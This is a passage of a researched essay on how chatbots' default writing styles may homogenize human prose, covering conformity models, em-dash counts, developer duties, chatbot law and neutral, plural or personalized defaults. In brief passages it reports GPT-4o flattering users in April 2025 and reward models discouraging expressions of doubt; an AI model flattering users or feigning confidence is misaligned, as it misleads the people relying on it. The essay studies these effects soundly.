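The researchers simulated 100 authors and measured diversity by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of proportions are identical. Diversity started at about 0.175 and ended at 0.057 without personalization and 0.171 with full personalization. With personalization, it dipped early and then partly recovered, because all the personalized models started from the same default and took time to diverge. A study of people's first weeks with a personalized model could therefore overestimate the lasting loss of diversity.

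### Effort and retraining

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models the weight on the default as depending on each user's effort rather than as a fixed habit. Describing what one wants takes time, and the AI fills in whatever the user leaves out with the population's average preference. People with common tastes accept the default, those with less common tastes explain more, and those with the most unusual tastes write the text themselves. People in between, whose tastes are just ordinary enough that correcting the default isn't worth the trouble, end up with the texts furthest from what they wanted.

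Castro and colleagues prove that the variance of outputs falls when everyone uses the AI, and that it falls further when users need more effort to explain what they want. This result fits the experiments by Jo and Raghavan, in which writers copied less from the chatbot when they could earn a bonus for originality.

Retraining is more harmful in this model. Training an AI on narrower outputs narrows the range of preferences it predicts and makes it harder to steer, so more people settle for the default and the next round of training data is narrower still. If everyone uses the AI and there is a limit to how unusual preferences can be, all outputs eventually become identical. If people can work without the AI, those with unusual tastes do, and their writing brings variety back into the training data. The monoculture model doesn't have this feedback because λ stays the same however hard the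 AI is to steer.

### Whether people conform too much

Thejaswi and colleagues also treat conformity as a choice. Their authors gain a reward, b, for being close to the standard style, which readers find clear and polished. They pay a cost, c, for departing from their own style, and they value being distinguishable from others by an amount θ. If all authors have the same values, each one chooses

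λ = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

while the authors as a group would do best with

λ = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

In both formulas, λ is zero if the numerator is negative. The second formula has 2θ because one author's distinctive style also helps everyone else stand out, a benefit the author has no reason to consider. If b is 3, θ is 1 and c is 2, everyone conforms by a half when a third would be best. Variety, measured by squared differences, would be 78% greater if everyone conformed by a third. If nobody values distinctiveness, the two formulas agree and conformity is simply useful standardization.

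The proof assumes that each author departs from the AI's style in a direction unrelated to everyone else's. That requires more features of style than authors, which is hard to imagine with a billion users. When authors depart in the same direction, the effect on others can reverse. Suppose two people write unusually long sentences. If the one whose sentences are shorter shortens them further, the other stands out more and is better off. Under further conditions, the researchers extend the result to authors who depart in opposing directions, but not to every population.

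They also argue that readers' enjoyment of variety would make the true loss larger. But standard writing is also easier to read, and the model includes this benefit only through the author's own reward. If the benefit to readers is large enough, people may conform too little. For example, people could easily conform too little in accident reports but too much in wedding speeches.

### Homogenization or many small varieties

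In the models above, people mostly become more alike or, at best, stay as different as they were. Personalization could also make them less alike. In *Could language models change language?* (July 2022), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott described both possibilities. If one language model serves many users, it favours similar words in similar contexts and reinforces the patterns in its training data. If each person has a model that adapts to their habits, language may instead split into many small varieties. Trott later called these possibilities the homogenization hypothesis and the nova hypothesis.

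The second outcome is more likely if people also use AI to read. Writers normally have to use language their readers understand. If a reader's model translates every message into the reader's preferred style, the writer no longer has to, and two colleagues' styles could diverge without either noticing. If AI helps only with writing, readers still have to understand the text themselves, which limits how far styles can diverge.

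Trott argues in *Language models and language change* that homogenization is more likely if most people use the same few models without customizing them, and if AI text varies less than human text. Many different customized models with varied output would favour the nova hypothesis. A more direct test of the hypotheses would be to follow the same people for several years and check whether the differences between them shrink or grow.

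Trott would bet on homogenization, partly because most people use one of a handful of models and make little effort to get varied output, and partly because feedback training seems to narrow what models write. In one experiment he discusses, people wrote essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained further on human feedback. The InstructGPT essays were more alike than those from either other group.

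In the variance formula, the nova outcome requires defaults that exaggerate people's differences. If everyone's default were twice as far from the average as their own style, in the same direction, a w of 0.2 would raise the variance by 44%. The monoculture model can't produce this increase, because its personalized styles always blend an author's preferred style with the population's. It therefore isn't evidence against the nova hypothesis.

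### Avoiding a style that sounds like AI

In a footnote, Trott adds a possibility he had overlooked, that people may deliberately write unlike a chatbot, for example by avoiding em dashes. In the illustration, w would then be negative. If everyone moved away from a shared default by a tenth of their distance from it, the variance would rise by 21%. But if everyone stopped using a particular word, such as "delve", their writing would become identical in that respect.

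Avoiding telltale features of AI writing can also hide how much people rely on AI. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, model writers who choose how much work to give an AI and whether to remove a telltale feature afterwards, such as words the AI overuses. Readers or software penalize texts with too much of that feature. In the model, use of the feature rises or stays the same when AI arrives, then falls or stays the same when detection begins. Yet some writers use AI more once detection begins. If they have to remove suspicious words even from their own prose, the AI's overuse of those words is no longer a reason to avoid it.

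Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this rise and fall in computer science abstracts on arXiv, using the 100 words that changed most in each of nine three-year periods. The pattern was far more common among style words in 2022–2025 than in any earlier period. They acknowledge that use of these words may have fallen simply because newer models use them less.

Kosch and colleagues prefer that explanation for CHI papers, because some marker words declined sharply and others didn't. But selective avoidance would produce the same pattern, and both explanations may be right at different times. The fall in "delve" that Geng and Trotta found came too soon for GPT-4o to explain it, while the 2026 CHI papers came after several generations of new models. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) also reports that both social media and formal writing converged towards AI-like patterns in 2023 and then partly reversed,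 which it attributes to avoidance.

Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, tested avoidance in an experiment. Participants edited a news article to make it sound more human, then passed it to the next person, in chains of up to five people. The task simulated an AI that had already learned the previous participants' tricks. Participants in every chain kept finding ways to make the text seem more human, by their own judgement, but the vocabulary became steadily less varied. This measures variety within each text, so it doesn't show that the texts became more alike. It suggests that people who try to sound human without coordinating may choose plainer words instead of inventing new ones.

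### What researchers would need to measure

Three quantities largely determine which of these outcomes to expect, and researchers have not measured any of them for everyday writing. The first is w, and Sakai and colleagues' results imply a value of about 0.93 for emails to a boss, which is probably too high even for people willing to use a draft. An estimate for the population would also need to account for how often people use drafts and how much that varies from person to person.

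The learning rate is just as uncertain. Yakura and colleagues detected an effect on word choice after a few minutes, while a study of students found almost no effect on the similarity of their essays a week later. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) finds a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but leaves open whether AI caused it. Estimating the rate would require repeated samples of the same people's unaided writing.

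The correlation between users' own styles and the default styles they receive may be the hardest to measure. It requires samples of each person's writing and of the chatbot's writing for that person before any instruction about style. AI companies could collect both with users' consent, while outside researchers would have to recruit people and record their chatbot sessions. The correlation might also no longer hold after a change to the chatbot's memory or personalization.

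## What developers are responsible for

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in a September 2025 interview that he lost more sleep over "very small decisions" about how a model behaves than over the large moral ones, because "it's talking to hundreds of millions of people", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). Roytburg (2025), in *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’*, reports him as saying that such decisions are "probably touching hundreds of millions of people". That phrase isn't in the transcript, where the number refers to how many people the model talks to, not how many a decision affects.

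Later in the interview Altman said that people had picked up ChatGPT's rhythm, diction and em dashes. He hadn't expected this, and he called it no big deal in itself but an example of the "unknown unknowns" that arise when so many people talk to one model. *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (Lake, 2025) reproduces a similar remark he had made on X two days before the interview. In that post he gave it as one of several possible reasons why online discussion of AI felt fake to him, along with hype and actual bots. Altman's impressions are weak evidence about language, but they show that the head of OpenAI knew by then that people might be picking up the model's style.

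When Carlson asked who made the moral decisions behind ChatGPT, Altman replied that "the person I think you should hold accountable for those calls is me". His answer was about moral decisions, so it takes a separate argument to show that a developer is also responsible for style choices such as punctuation and bullet points. That argument has four premises: a model must have some default style, the developer controls it, its effects can be foreseen and measured, and no single user can see or correct an effect on the whole population.

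### Why some default is unavoidable

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the standard case for this premise in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), using the example of a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director has to put something first. She could choose the order that is best for the customers, a random order, the order that makes them fattest, or the order that gives them what they would have chosen on their own. She may not be able to follow the last option, though it sounds the most respectful, because if the order changes what people choose, they may have no earlier preference.

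Many chatbot users have never thought about whether they want headings. A developer could vary the layout at random, but that is also a policy, and it would irritate users. The developer could instead make every new user choose a style, but Sunstein and Thaler point out that people sometimes don't want to choose, so forcing them to is partly paternalistic too.

Sunstein and Thaler go on to argue that whoever sets a default should steer people towards what is good for them and leave them free to opt out. The argument for responsibility doesn't depend on that conclusion, because a developer may be responsible for a default without having any right to use it to improve people's prose.

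### How far developers control it

Em dashes are easy to count, and their frequency shows how much the default style differs between companies. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, its later GPT-5.4 used 1.43, and two Llama models from Meta used none. Eight published essays by people ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 and averaged 3.23, so even GPT-4.1 was within the human range. The samples were small, about 10,000 words for most models, and they don't show whether OpenAI reduced the dashes on purpose. But two models from one company could hardly differ this much if the habit came from the English language or from training on the web.

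The political theorist Langdon Winner gave a more general account of such control in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), arguing that the design of a road or a machine can settle how people live together, much as a law does. His best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island. He says the planner Robert Moses designed them to keep out buses, and therefore the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode the buses. Joerges replies in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that the story "turns out to be counterfactual".

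Winner has better examples for this purpose, because nobody in them meant harm. Buildings, buses and pavements excluded disabled people from public life mostly because of long neglect, but once campaigners had pointed this out, justice still required a remedy. The mechanical tomato harvester was not a plot either, but only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

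Winner also warns that designers have the most freedom when a technology is new, since equipment, investment and habit soon make their choices hard to change. This is only partly true of chatbots, because developers can still easily change a model's style later, though the habits people have learned from it may be harder to change.

### Effects that no single user can see

Altman's surprise about em dashes was reasonable for someone releasing a chatbot in 2022. Developers can no longer use surprise as an excuse, because they now know that people can pick up a model's habits. They also know how to look for the effect, since outside researchers have done so using only podcasts, abstracts and press releases.

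An individual user is much worse placed. She sees one well-organized email and can't see that thousands of strangers have sent one like it. Even if she found out, writing her own emails by hand would barely change the total. A group can also end up worse off when everyone in it chooses sensibly, as *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves for hiring. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

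An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, which multiplies a ranking's likelihood by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. With a factor of 0.5, a human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, while the algorithm, with a factor of 0.46, does so 60% of the time.

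| The firm uses | Its rival uses | Average value of the firm's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 6.21 |
| Algorithm | Human | 6.38 |
| Human | Algorithm | 6.14 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 6.18 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 6.18 when they could have had 6.21. When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires second has to take that ranking's second choice, including any mistakes in the ranking. A separate evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion.

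The loss in this example is only about half a percent. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general model with any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that even in the worst case, firms choosing selfishly get at least half of the best possible total, which they call reassuring. This guarantee requires rankings to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, and the loss has no limit without that condition.

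Only one firm can hire a candidate, but any number of people can use the same phrase, so the hiring theorem doesn't establish that a shared style does harm. It does undermine the inference that a default must be fine for everyone because each user is happy with it. The monoculture model of Thejaswi and colleagues gives a similar result for style itself, under its assumptions, because one person's distinctive writing also helps others stand out.

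### Whether users can change the style themselves

Users can't always change a model's default style by asking. Many people asked ChatGPT to stop using em dashes, for example. It has had custom instructions since July 2023, when Willison's *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* examined how they worked, but for more than two years users could forbid em dashes there and still get them. According to heise online's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI knew of the problem but had been unable to solve it.

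In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, Altman announced as a "small but happy win" that ChatGPT now obeyed instructions not to use em dashes. OpenAI added that this worked only for people who put the instruction in their custom instructions. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* noted that the default had not changed and that some users told Altman they were still getting the dashes.

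Freeburg later tested how well four models followed such requests in an ordinary prompt. The figures are em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Style instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| No Markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| No Markdown and no em dashes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

Asking for no Markdown removed all headings, bullets and bold type from the output of all four models, and almost all of it from the other models Freeburg tried. Users who want plain paragraphs can therefore usually get them. Requests about punctuation worked less consistently, depending on the model. Users also have to notice a habit before they can ask the model to drop it, which is easy with em dashes but hard with a slight shortage of "is" and "are".

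Even a style setting that works perfectly changes only the text a model writes for one user. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025) quotes someone who liked em dashes and hoped to use them again "without being falsely accused of relying on unedited AI writing". That person's own settings could not fix the problem, because it came from what ChatGPT had written for other people. Working controls are therefore a good answer to users who complain about the answers they get, but do little for people who complain about how the default has affected everyone else's writing or the reputation of the em dash.

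### Competition, institutions and language change

Competition pushes developers to fix things that users notice and dislike. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). Sunstein and Thaler make a similar point about their cafeteria, which would lose customers if it served healthy food that tasted terrible. But they add that the director keeps considerable freedom where customers have no settled preferences. Most people probably have no settled preferences about the layout of a model's answers.

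Competition also rewards developers for pleasing the person choosing a model. A user has little reason to leave a chatbot because its emails resemble other people's, and a rival may not offer much variety anyway. Abdulhai and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, conclude that writing converges even when people use models from different companies. Freeburg's em-dash counts are a partial exception, since a writer who wanted fewer dashes could have switched from GPT-4.1 to Llama.

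A stronger reply is that schools, employers and editors decide what counts as good professional writing, and a chatbot only supplies drafts. An employer does have this power, since it can set style instructions for its staff's chatbot or refuse bulleted memos. But schools, employers and editors may not use their power, and press releases from the US Congress suggest that an established convention may not be enough to keep out a chatbot's default style.

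The Associated Press stylebook, which American press writing generally follows, puts a space on each side of a dash, but chatbots often leave the spaces out. Czuma (2026), in *The em-dash em-beds in Congress*, counted unspaced dashes in 146,239 press releases from 480 congressional offices. The rate was between 0.10 and 0.12 per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024 and 0.217 in 2025. The share of releases with at least one rose from about 13% in 2021–2023 to 24.8%. Hyphens stayed about as common, so the increase did not come simply from software converting hyphens into dashes. A companion study, *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), found a rise in medical preprints too.

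Czuma treats the result as exploratory, with good reason. There was no jump when ChatGPT came out, and nearly all of the increase came in 2025, when a new Congress also brought new staff. The 224 offices present in every year had almost the same rise, from 0.103 to 0.192, but their staff may have changed. The study also failed one of its own checks, because about 5% of the cleaned releases still had a dash near the start, where the place and date appear, compared with a limit of 2%. Later checks suggest that this doesn't explain the rise. Spaced dashes became more common as well, so offices may have been using more dashes of every kind. Still, if AI drafts were the cause, the staff who approved them accepted a break with a convention of their own trade.

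The last reply is that language has always changed, and people have always complained about it. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, gives some support for being relaxed about the change. Burtch compared programs submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science site, and found that the code had become more alike in its literal wording, but found no evidence that the contestants' approaches to the problems had. If the same is true of prose, people may end up using the same phrases but keep their own ideas.

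Code is a favourable case for this view because a program does the same thing however its author lays it out. But much of what a letter of condolence offers is in its wording. Language changes, but that doesn't excuse anyone who uses a position of control to change it. The Associated Press also tells people where to put their dashes, but it publishes its rules in a book, so editors can look them up and dispute them. It is reasonable to expect a developer who shapes punctuation on a larger scale to be at least as open about its rules.

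### Choices, by-products and shared convergence

The four premises apply most fully to features of a style that the developer chose as defaults, such as the more concise answers OpenAI has recently built into its models. The company knew what it was doing and could have done otherwise, so it owes people its reasons and has to answer for consequences it could have predicted.

It would be unfair to blame a company for a habit it never noticed as if it had chosen it. OpenAI, for example, didn't intend ChatGPT to mention goblins so often. But Winner's example of inaccessible buildings suggests that companies are responsible for looking for such habits with reasonable care and correcting them once someone points them out. How much care is reasonable depends on what is at stake. A company needn't track how often its model uses every noun, but it should check for unearned confidence, which can mislead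 people about medicine or money. Once a company learns of an unintended habit and keeps it, the habit is hard to distinguish from a choice, as was already the case with the em dash well before November 2025.

Responsibility is harder to assign when models from several companies converge on a similar style. Each developer can say, perhaps truthfully, that changing its own model would make little difference because the others would keep writing in much the same way. If that excused one developer, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible for the largest effect. It makes more sense to hold each company responsible for its own contribution, roughly in proportion to how many people use its models, and to expect all of them to share what they measure. OpenAI, with more than a billion users, can't claim to have as little influence on written English as a start-up with 10,000.

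### Five duties

Developers should first measure what their defaults do to users' writing. OpenAI's goblin count covered the model's output, which is easier to measure. To measure the effect on users, developers need to sample what people write without the chatbot, before and after months of using it, as Sakai and colleagues have suggested researchers do. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), which proposes designs for AI writing tools, recommends that any tool that learns a user's style ask people to opt in, collect as little data as possible, state how long it keeps the data and let users delete it. The same safeguards would suit these writing samples, which are sensitive.

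Of its duties as a developer, OpenAI has gone furthest in announcing changes. After the flattery episode it promised to announce even subtle changes, and its release notes now describe many of them. In May 2026 it told users that a new default model would use "fewer gratuitous emoji", and paying users could keep the previous model for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). An announcement is much more useful when the old model remains available for a while, because people can compare the two versions and object. However, teachers and editors who receive text written with a chatbot may never read its release notes.

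A developer should also explain its reasons. Altman defended the Model Spec to Carlson by saying that people need to be able to tell a bug from intended behaviour. That is an equally good reason to keep the style rules that OpenAI has since deleted. OpenAI did better in its account of the goblins, where it named the cause and admitted that it had been slow to look for it.

Developers have to test whether their controls work. *Who Owns the Text?* asks for AI influence on writing to be "transparent, tunable, and reversible". An instruction that a chatbot accepts and then ignores is worse than no instruction, because the user believes it is being followed. Freeburg, an independent researcher, tested twelve models with a few short prompts, so cost shouldn't be much of an obstacle to a large company doing similar tests before a release.

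The duty to consult those affected is the least developed. Altman said that OpenAI had consulted "hundreds of moral philosophers" and other specialists about the Model Spec, and that users had sometimes persuaded it that a rule blocked something valuable. This is his own account, and his examples concern what ChatGPT should refuse to do. He also said that ChatGPT should reflect a weighted average of the moral views of its users, and eventually of humanity. But a chatbot's style also affects many people who have never used one, such as teachers who mark essays, managers who read memos and writers whose dashes now make readers suspect they used AI. Moral philosophers can't speak for these people, and an average of users' views doesn't include theirs.

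### What the law covers

These duties are moral, and the closest American rules overlap with them only partly. California's companion chatbot law, *CA SB243*, defines these chatbots as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by having human-like features and keeping up a relationship over time. Tone therefore affects whether the law applies, and a developer who makes a chatbot's default tone warmer may bring it closer to the definition.

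Once a chatbot meets that definition, the law's main duties concern safety and honesty about what the user is talking to. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) lists telling users that they are talking to such a chatbot, having procedures against harmful content such as encouragement of suicide, and reporting to the state each year. These duties don't cover how the chatbot lays out an answer or how formal it sounds. Most of them took effect in January 2026, and the annual reports begin in July 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The firm adds that the duties apply to anyone who offers such a chatbot to users, as well as to its developer. New York passed a law with similar transparency and safety provisions earlier in 2025, but California's was the first with specific protections for minors (Future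 of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*).

Federal neutrality rules apply to the language models that US government agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a December 2025 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It also prompts agencies to review existing contracts, and Government Executive (2025) reports a deadline of 11 March 2026 for their internal updates. In May 2026, the Department of Energy issued a letter to apply the principles to its own purchasing.

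Under the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's output, unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. A tone that favoured one party could break this rule, but a preference for lists with headings could not, unless someone showed that it carried a partisan judgment. The word "intentionally" also seems to exclude by-products of training. The truth-seeking principle is closer to ordinary style because it requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. How confident an answer sounds is part of its tone, so a federal buyer can object to a model's style on this one point. Reward models that give answers lower scores for expressing doubt push chatbots away from acknowledging uncertainty.

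## Arguments for neutral, plural and user-adaptive defaults

A developer who can measure and explain a default style must still decide what it should be. *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (Sunstein, 2012) compares three ways an institution can handle such decisions. It can set one default for everyone, make people choose for themselves, or set a default for each person based on what it knows about them. Sunstein considers both the time and effort people spend deciding and the harm when they end up with the wrong option.

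By this test, a single default works best when people are unfamiliar with the subject, would rather not choose and want much the same thing. Making them choose works best under the opposite conditions. Personalized defaults can suit different people without any effort on their part, but only if the defaults are accurate and set by someone trustworthy, and people can opt out.

Writing style seems well suited to personalized defaults. Users want different things, so one style will suit many of them badly, but a chatbot that asked about headings and formality before every answer would be tiresome. Constant choosing also favours people with time to spare. Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who says that the rich have many decisions made for them, while the poor have to be responsible for everything. Similarly, a large firm can write a system prompt for its staff, while someone on a free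 plan gets the developer's default.

Sunstein also warns against simply following the majority. If 55% of people slightly prefer option A and 45% strongly prefer option B, he would probably choose B. A reward model trained on votes would score A higher, because votes don't record how much people care. Opt-out rates are another possible guide. If 2% of people opt out of one default and 50% opt out of another, the first is probably better. But people also keep defaults out of inertia, so a low rate of complaints about bullet points is only weak evidence that users like them.

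Effects on other people can outweigh users' preferences. Sunstein sees a strong argument for choosing a default that doesn't harm third parties over one that does. Stylistic convergence may be such a harm.

### A neutral default

A single neutral style has three advantages. Users know what to expect, and so do the people who read what they send. Everyone gets the same kind of answer, whatever their name, spelling or politics. And a model that doesn't adjust to the user has one fewer way to flatter them, though it can still flatter every user, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. The linguist James Milroy (2007) considers uniformity particularly desirable in legal, commercial and official writing, which has to be clear and unambiguous.

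A neutral style has to be based on some existing way of writing. Milroy (2001), in *Language ideologies and the consequences of standardization*, defines standardization as "the imposition of uniformity upon a class of objects". In language, that means promoting one way of writing over the others, which some people already use and others have to learn. Rosina Lippi-Green used the phrase "myth of the standard language" for the belief that one variety is inherently better or more correct, and *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) applies the phrase to chatbots.

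In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested which varieties of English ChatGPT used in its replies. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties, and counted how often ten typical features of each variety appeared in the messages and the replies. Replies to American English had 78% as many of its features as the messages did, and replies to British English had 72%. The figure was 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian, 10% for Kenyan, and 4% or less for Irish, African American, Scottish, Singaporean and Jamaican English.

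The British figure is misleadingly high because nearly all the British features that remained in the replies are also ordinary American grammar. British spelling became much rarer, and the model mostly wrote American English regardless of who it was answering.

Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, they rated those to the other varieties 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension. Asking GPT-3.5 to imitate the user's variety made stereotyping and comprehension worse. GPT-4's imitations were warmer than GPT-3.5's and showed better comprehension, but they contained more stereotyping. Both models are now obsolete, so these percentages don't describe current models, but they show that a uniform style can coexist with unequal treatment.

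More recent tests still find standard English as the default. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests, each in standard American English and in several other versions with the same content. They ignored anything a reply had copied from the request and calculated:

convergence ratio = difference between the replies ÷ difference between the requests

Both differences are in how densely a text uses the features of a variety. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests, and a ratio of 0 means the model writes the same way to everyone.

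In one open model, OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 before any training on answers to 0.120 after training on example answers and 0.058 after training on preferences. The ratio for African American English started at only 0.022 and fell to almost zero. But the model still answered formal requests more formally after training, with a ratio of 0.141, so a user could make it more formal than its default but hardly less formal. Five chatbots in public use behaved similarly with African American English, although they often answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin.

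Kou and colleagues also examined the preference stage of training. They took pairs of replies with identical content, one in the user's variety of English and one in standard English, and checked which reply that stage had made more likely. In all ten model families, after adjustment for how likely each reply had been before, the stage favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The gap was small, about 2% in likelihood per token. The researchers chose this comparison after registering their plans. The result of their planned test was in the same direction in nine families but was statistically clear in only two.

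Some evidence suggests that models answer less well when questions are not in a standard dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that three models had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in other varieties. In Chicano English, the models got between 5% and 11% of them wrong on a broad knowledge test, but less than 1% on a science test. Starting only from correct answers exaggerates the loss, because rewording could turn a lucky answer into a wrong one but could not improve the score. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested a chatbot with 1,440 questions, many about shopping, such as how two kinds of television compare. The chatbot gave unsure answers more often when the question was in a minoritized dialect, and most often when it also had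 typing errors. The problem is not limited to English. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), a study of Arabic, cites work in which models linked Bavarian and Alemannic German with negative adjectives.

*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that if a chatbot works better in standard English, people have a reason to switch to standard English, and a ranking of dialects starts to look like a technical fact.

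This is a stronger objection to calling a standard style neutral than to using one. People who speak Singlish at home may well want a chatbot to answer in standard English, particularly if its Singlish is a caricature. Kou and colleagues themselves say that a variety's speakers should decide whether a model replies in it. A developer can defend standard English as a style that many people can read, provided it doesn't pretend that the style requires the same effort from everyone.

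### Approximate neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar problem in politics in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that a model can't be politically neutral, because moderate views are political positions too, silence favours the stronger side, and training data and raters introduce biases. But they hold, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it.

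Four of these approaches apply to single answers: refusing to answer, answering only a related factual question, presenting every reasonable view, and labelling the answer's bias. Three apply to a whole system, which can treat all users alike, reflect each user's bias, or come with a description of its biases. The last applies to the whole market, where people could compare many models with different biases.

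The argument about silence applies very well to style, since a model still has a default style if its developer does nothing. The argument about the middle applies too. A level of formality halfway between Japanese and American office email is just another level, and might suit neither office.

A model can stay neutral about whom to vote for by refusing to answer, but it can't stay neutral about style that way, because even a refusal has a tone and a length. Presenting every reasonable view is awkward because it produces a style of its own. Fisher and colleagues concede that such answers tend to be wordy. When they tested models on political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, which suited the questions. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also presented several views on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. Balanced answers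 can spread from subjects where people reasonably disagree to ones where they mostly don't, and the headed list of reasons for and against telling the manager about a wrong price list looks like another example.

Less is also at stake in style than in politics. A slanted answer about an election harms the reader as a citizen, which is hard to say of an answer with too many headings. Neutrality therefore matters less for style, and people are less likely to check for it. This makes labelling the most useful of the eight proposals for style. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label" that sets out a model's leanings along several dimensions. A style label would be easier to compile, since it could give the average length of answers, the share that contain lists, the variety of English used, and how often the model expresses doubt. An employer could read the label before buying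 a model, though it wouldn't make the style neutral.

### Plural defaults

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of what it would mean for a model to serve many kinds of people at once. It describes three kinds of pluralism in values and opinions, which can be applied to style fairly easily.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a resignation letter, it might write one brisk version and one grateful one. A steerable model faithfully takes on a particular perspective or manner when someone specifies it, as a personality preset is meant to do. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population of people would:

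chance that the model uses style s = share of the population that would use style s

A model could reproduce the mix of styles people use, answering a question with a list 30% of the time if 30% of people would. This would preserve the overall mix, but a user might get a list one day and an essay the next for no apparent reason. It also wouldn't match styles to people, and defaults assigned at random preserve little of the variety between writers. Steerable styles are more consistent and preserve more of that variety, as long as people end up with the right one.

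Training a model to do any of this requires knowing what different people want, and ordinary preference data may not reveal it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Each participant saw 20 of 60 requests, with four answers to each. Three of the answers differed in the values they expressed, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or personal freedom against security. The fourth was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

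People within each country disagreed widely. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same requests in English, and nearly all the answers leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. Their main analysis, however, left out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, so the 41% figure excludes the times when people were content with a default.

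The more useful finding is that raters need more varied answers to choose from. If all four answers are secular, a rater's choice can't show that she wanted a religious one. When models wrote four answers independently, only 15% of sets contained at least one with traditional values. This rose to 60% when the researchers asked one model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values". Four training methods could then learn all four values much better. Models retrained on choices among the independent answers beat the originals hardly more often than chance, while those retrained on choices among the varied answers won roughly 70–90% of the time.

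Meta used this method to build a dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests. With only one vote on each request, researchers couldn't tell a careless rater from a member of a group with different tastes.

The dataset covers values, and nobody has built an equivalent for layout or tone on this scale, but the same problem arises there. If every candidate answer has headings, raters can't vote for plain prose, and the developer will conclude that users are happy with headings. Asking one model for four answers in deliberately different layouts would be an easy way to find out which layout raters prefer.

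### Public consultation

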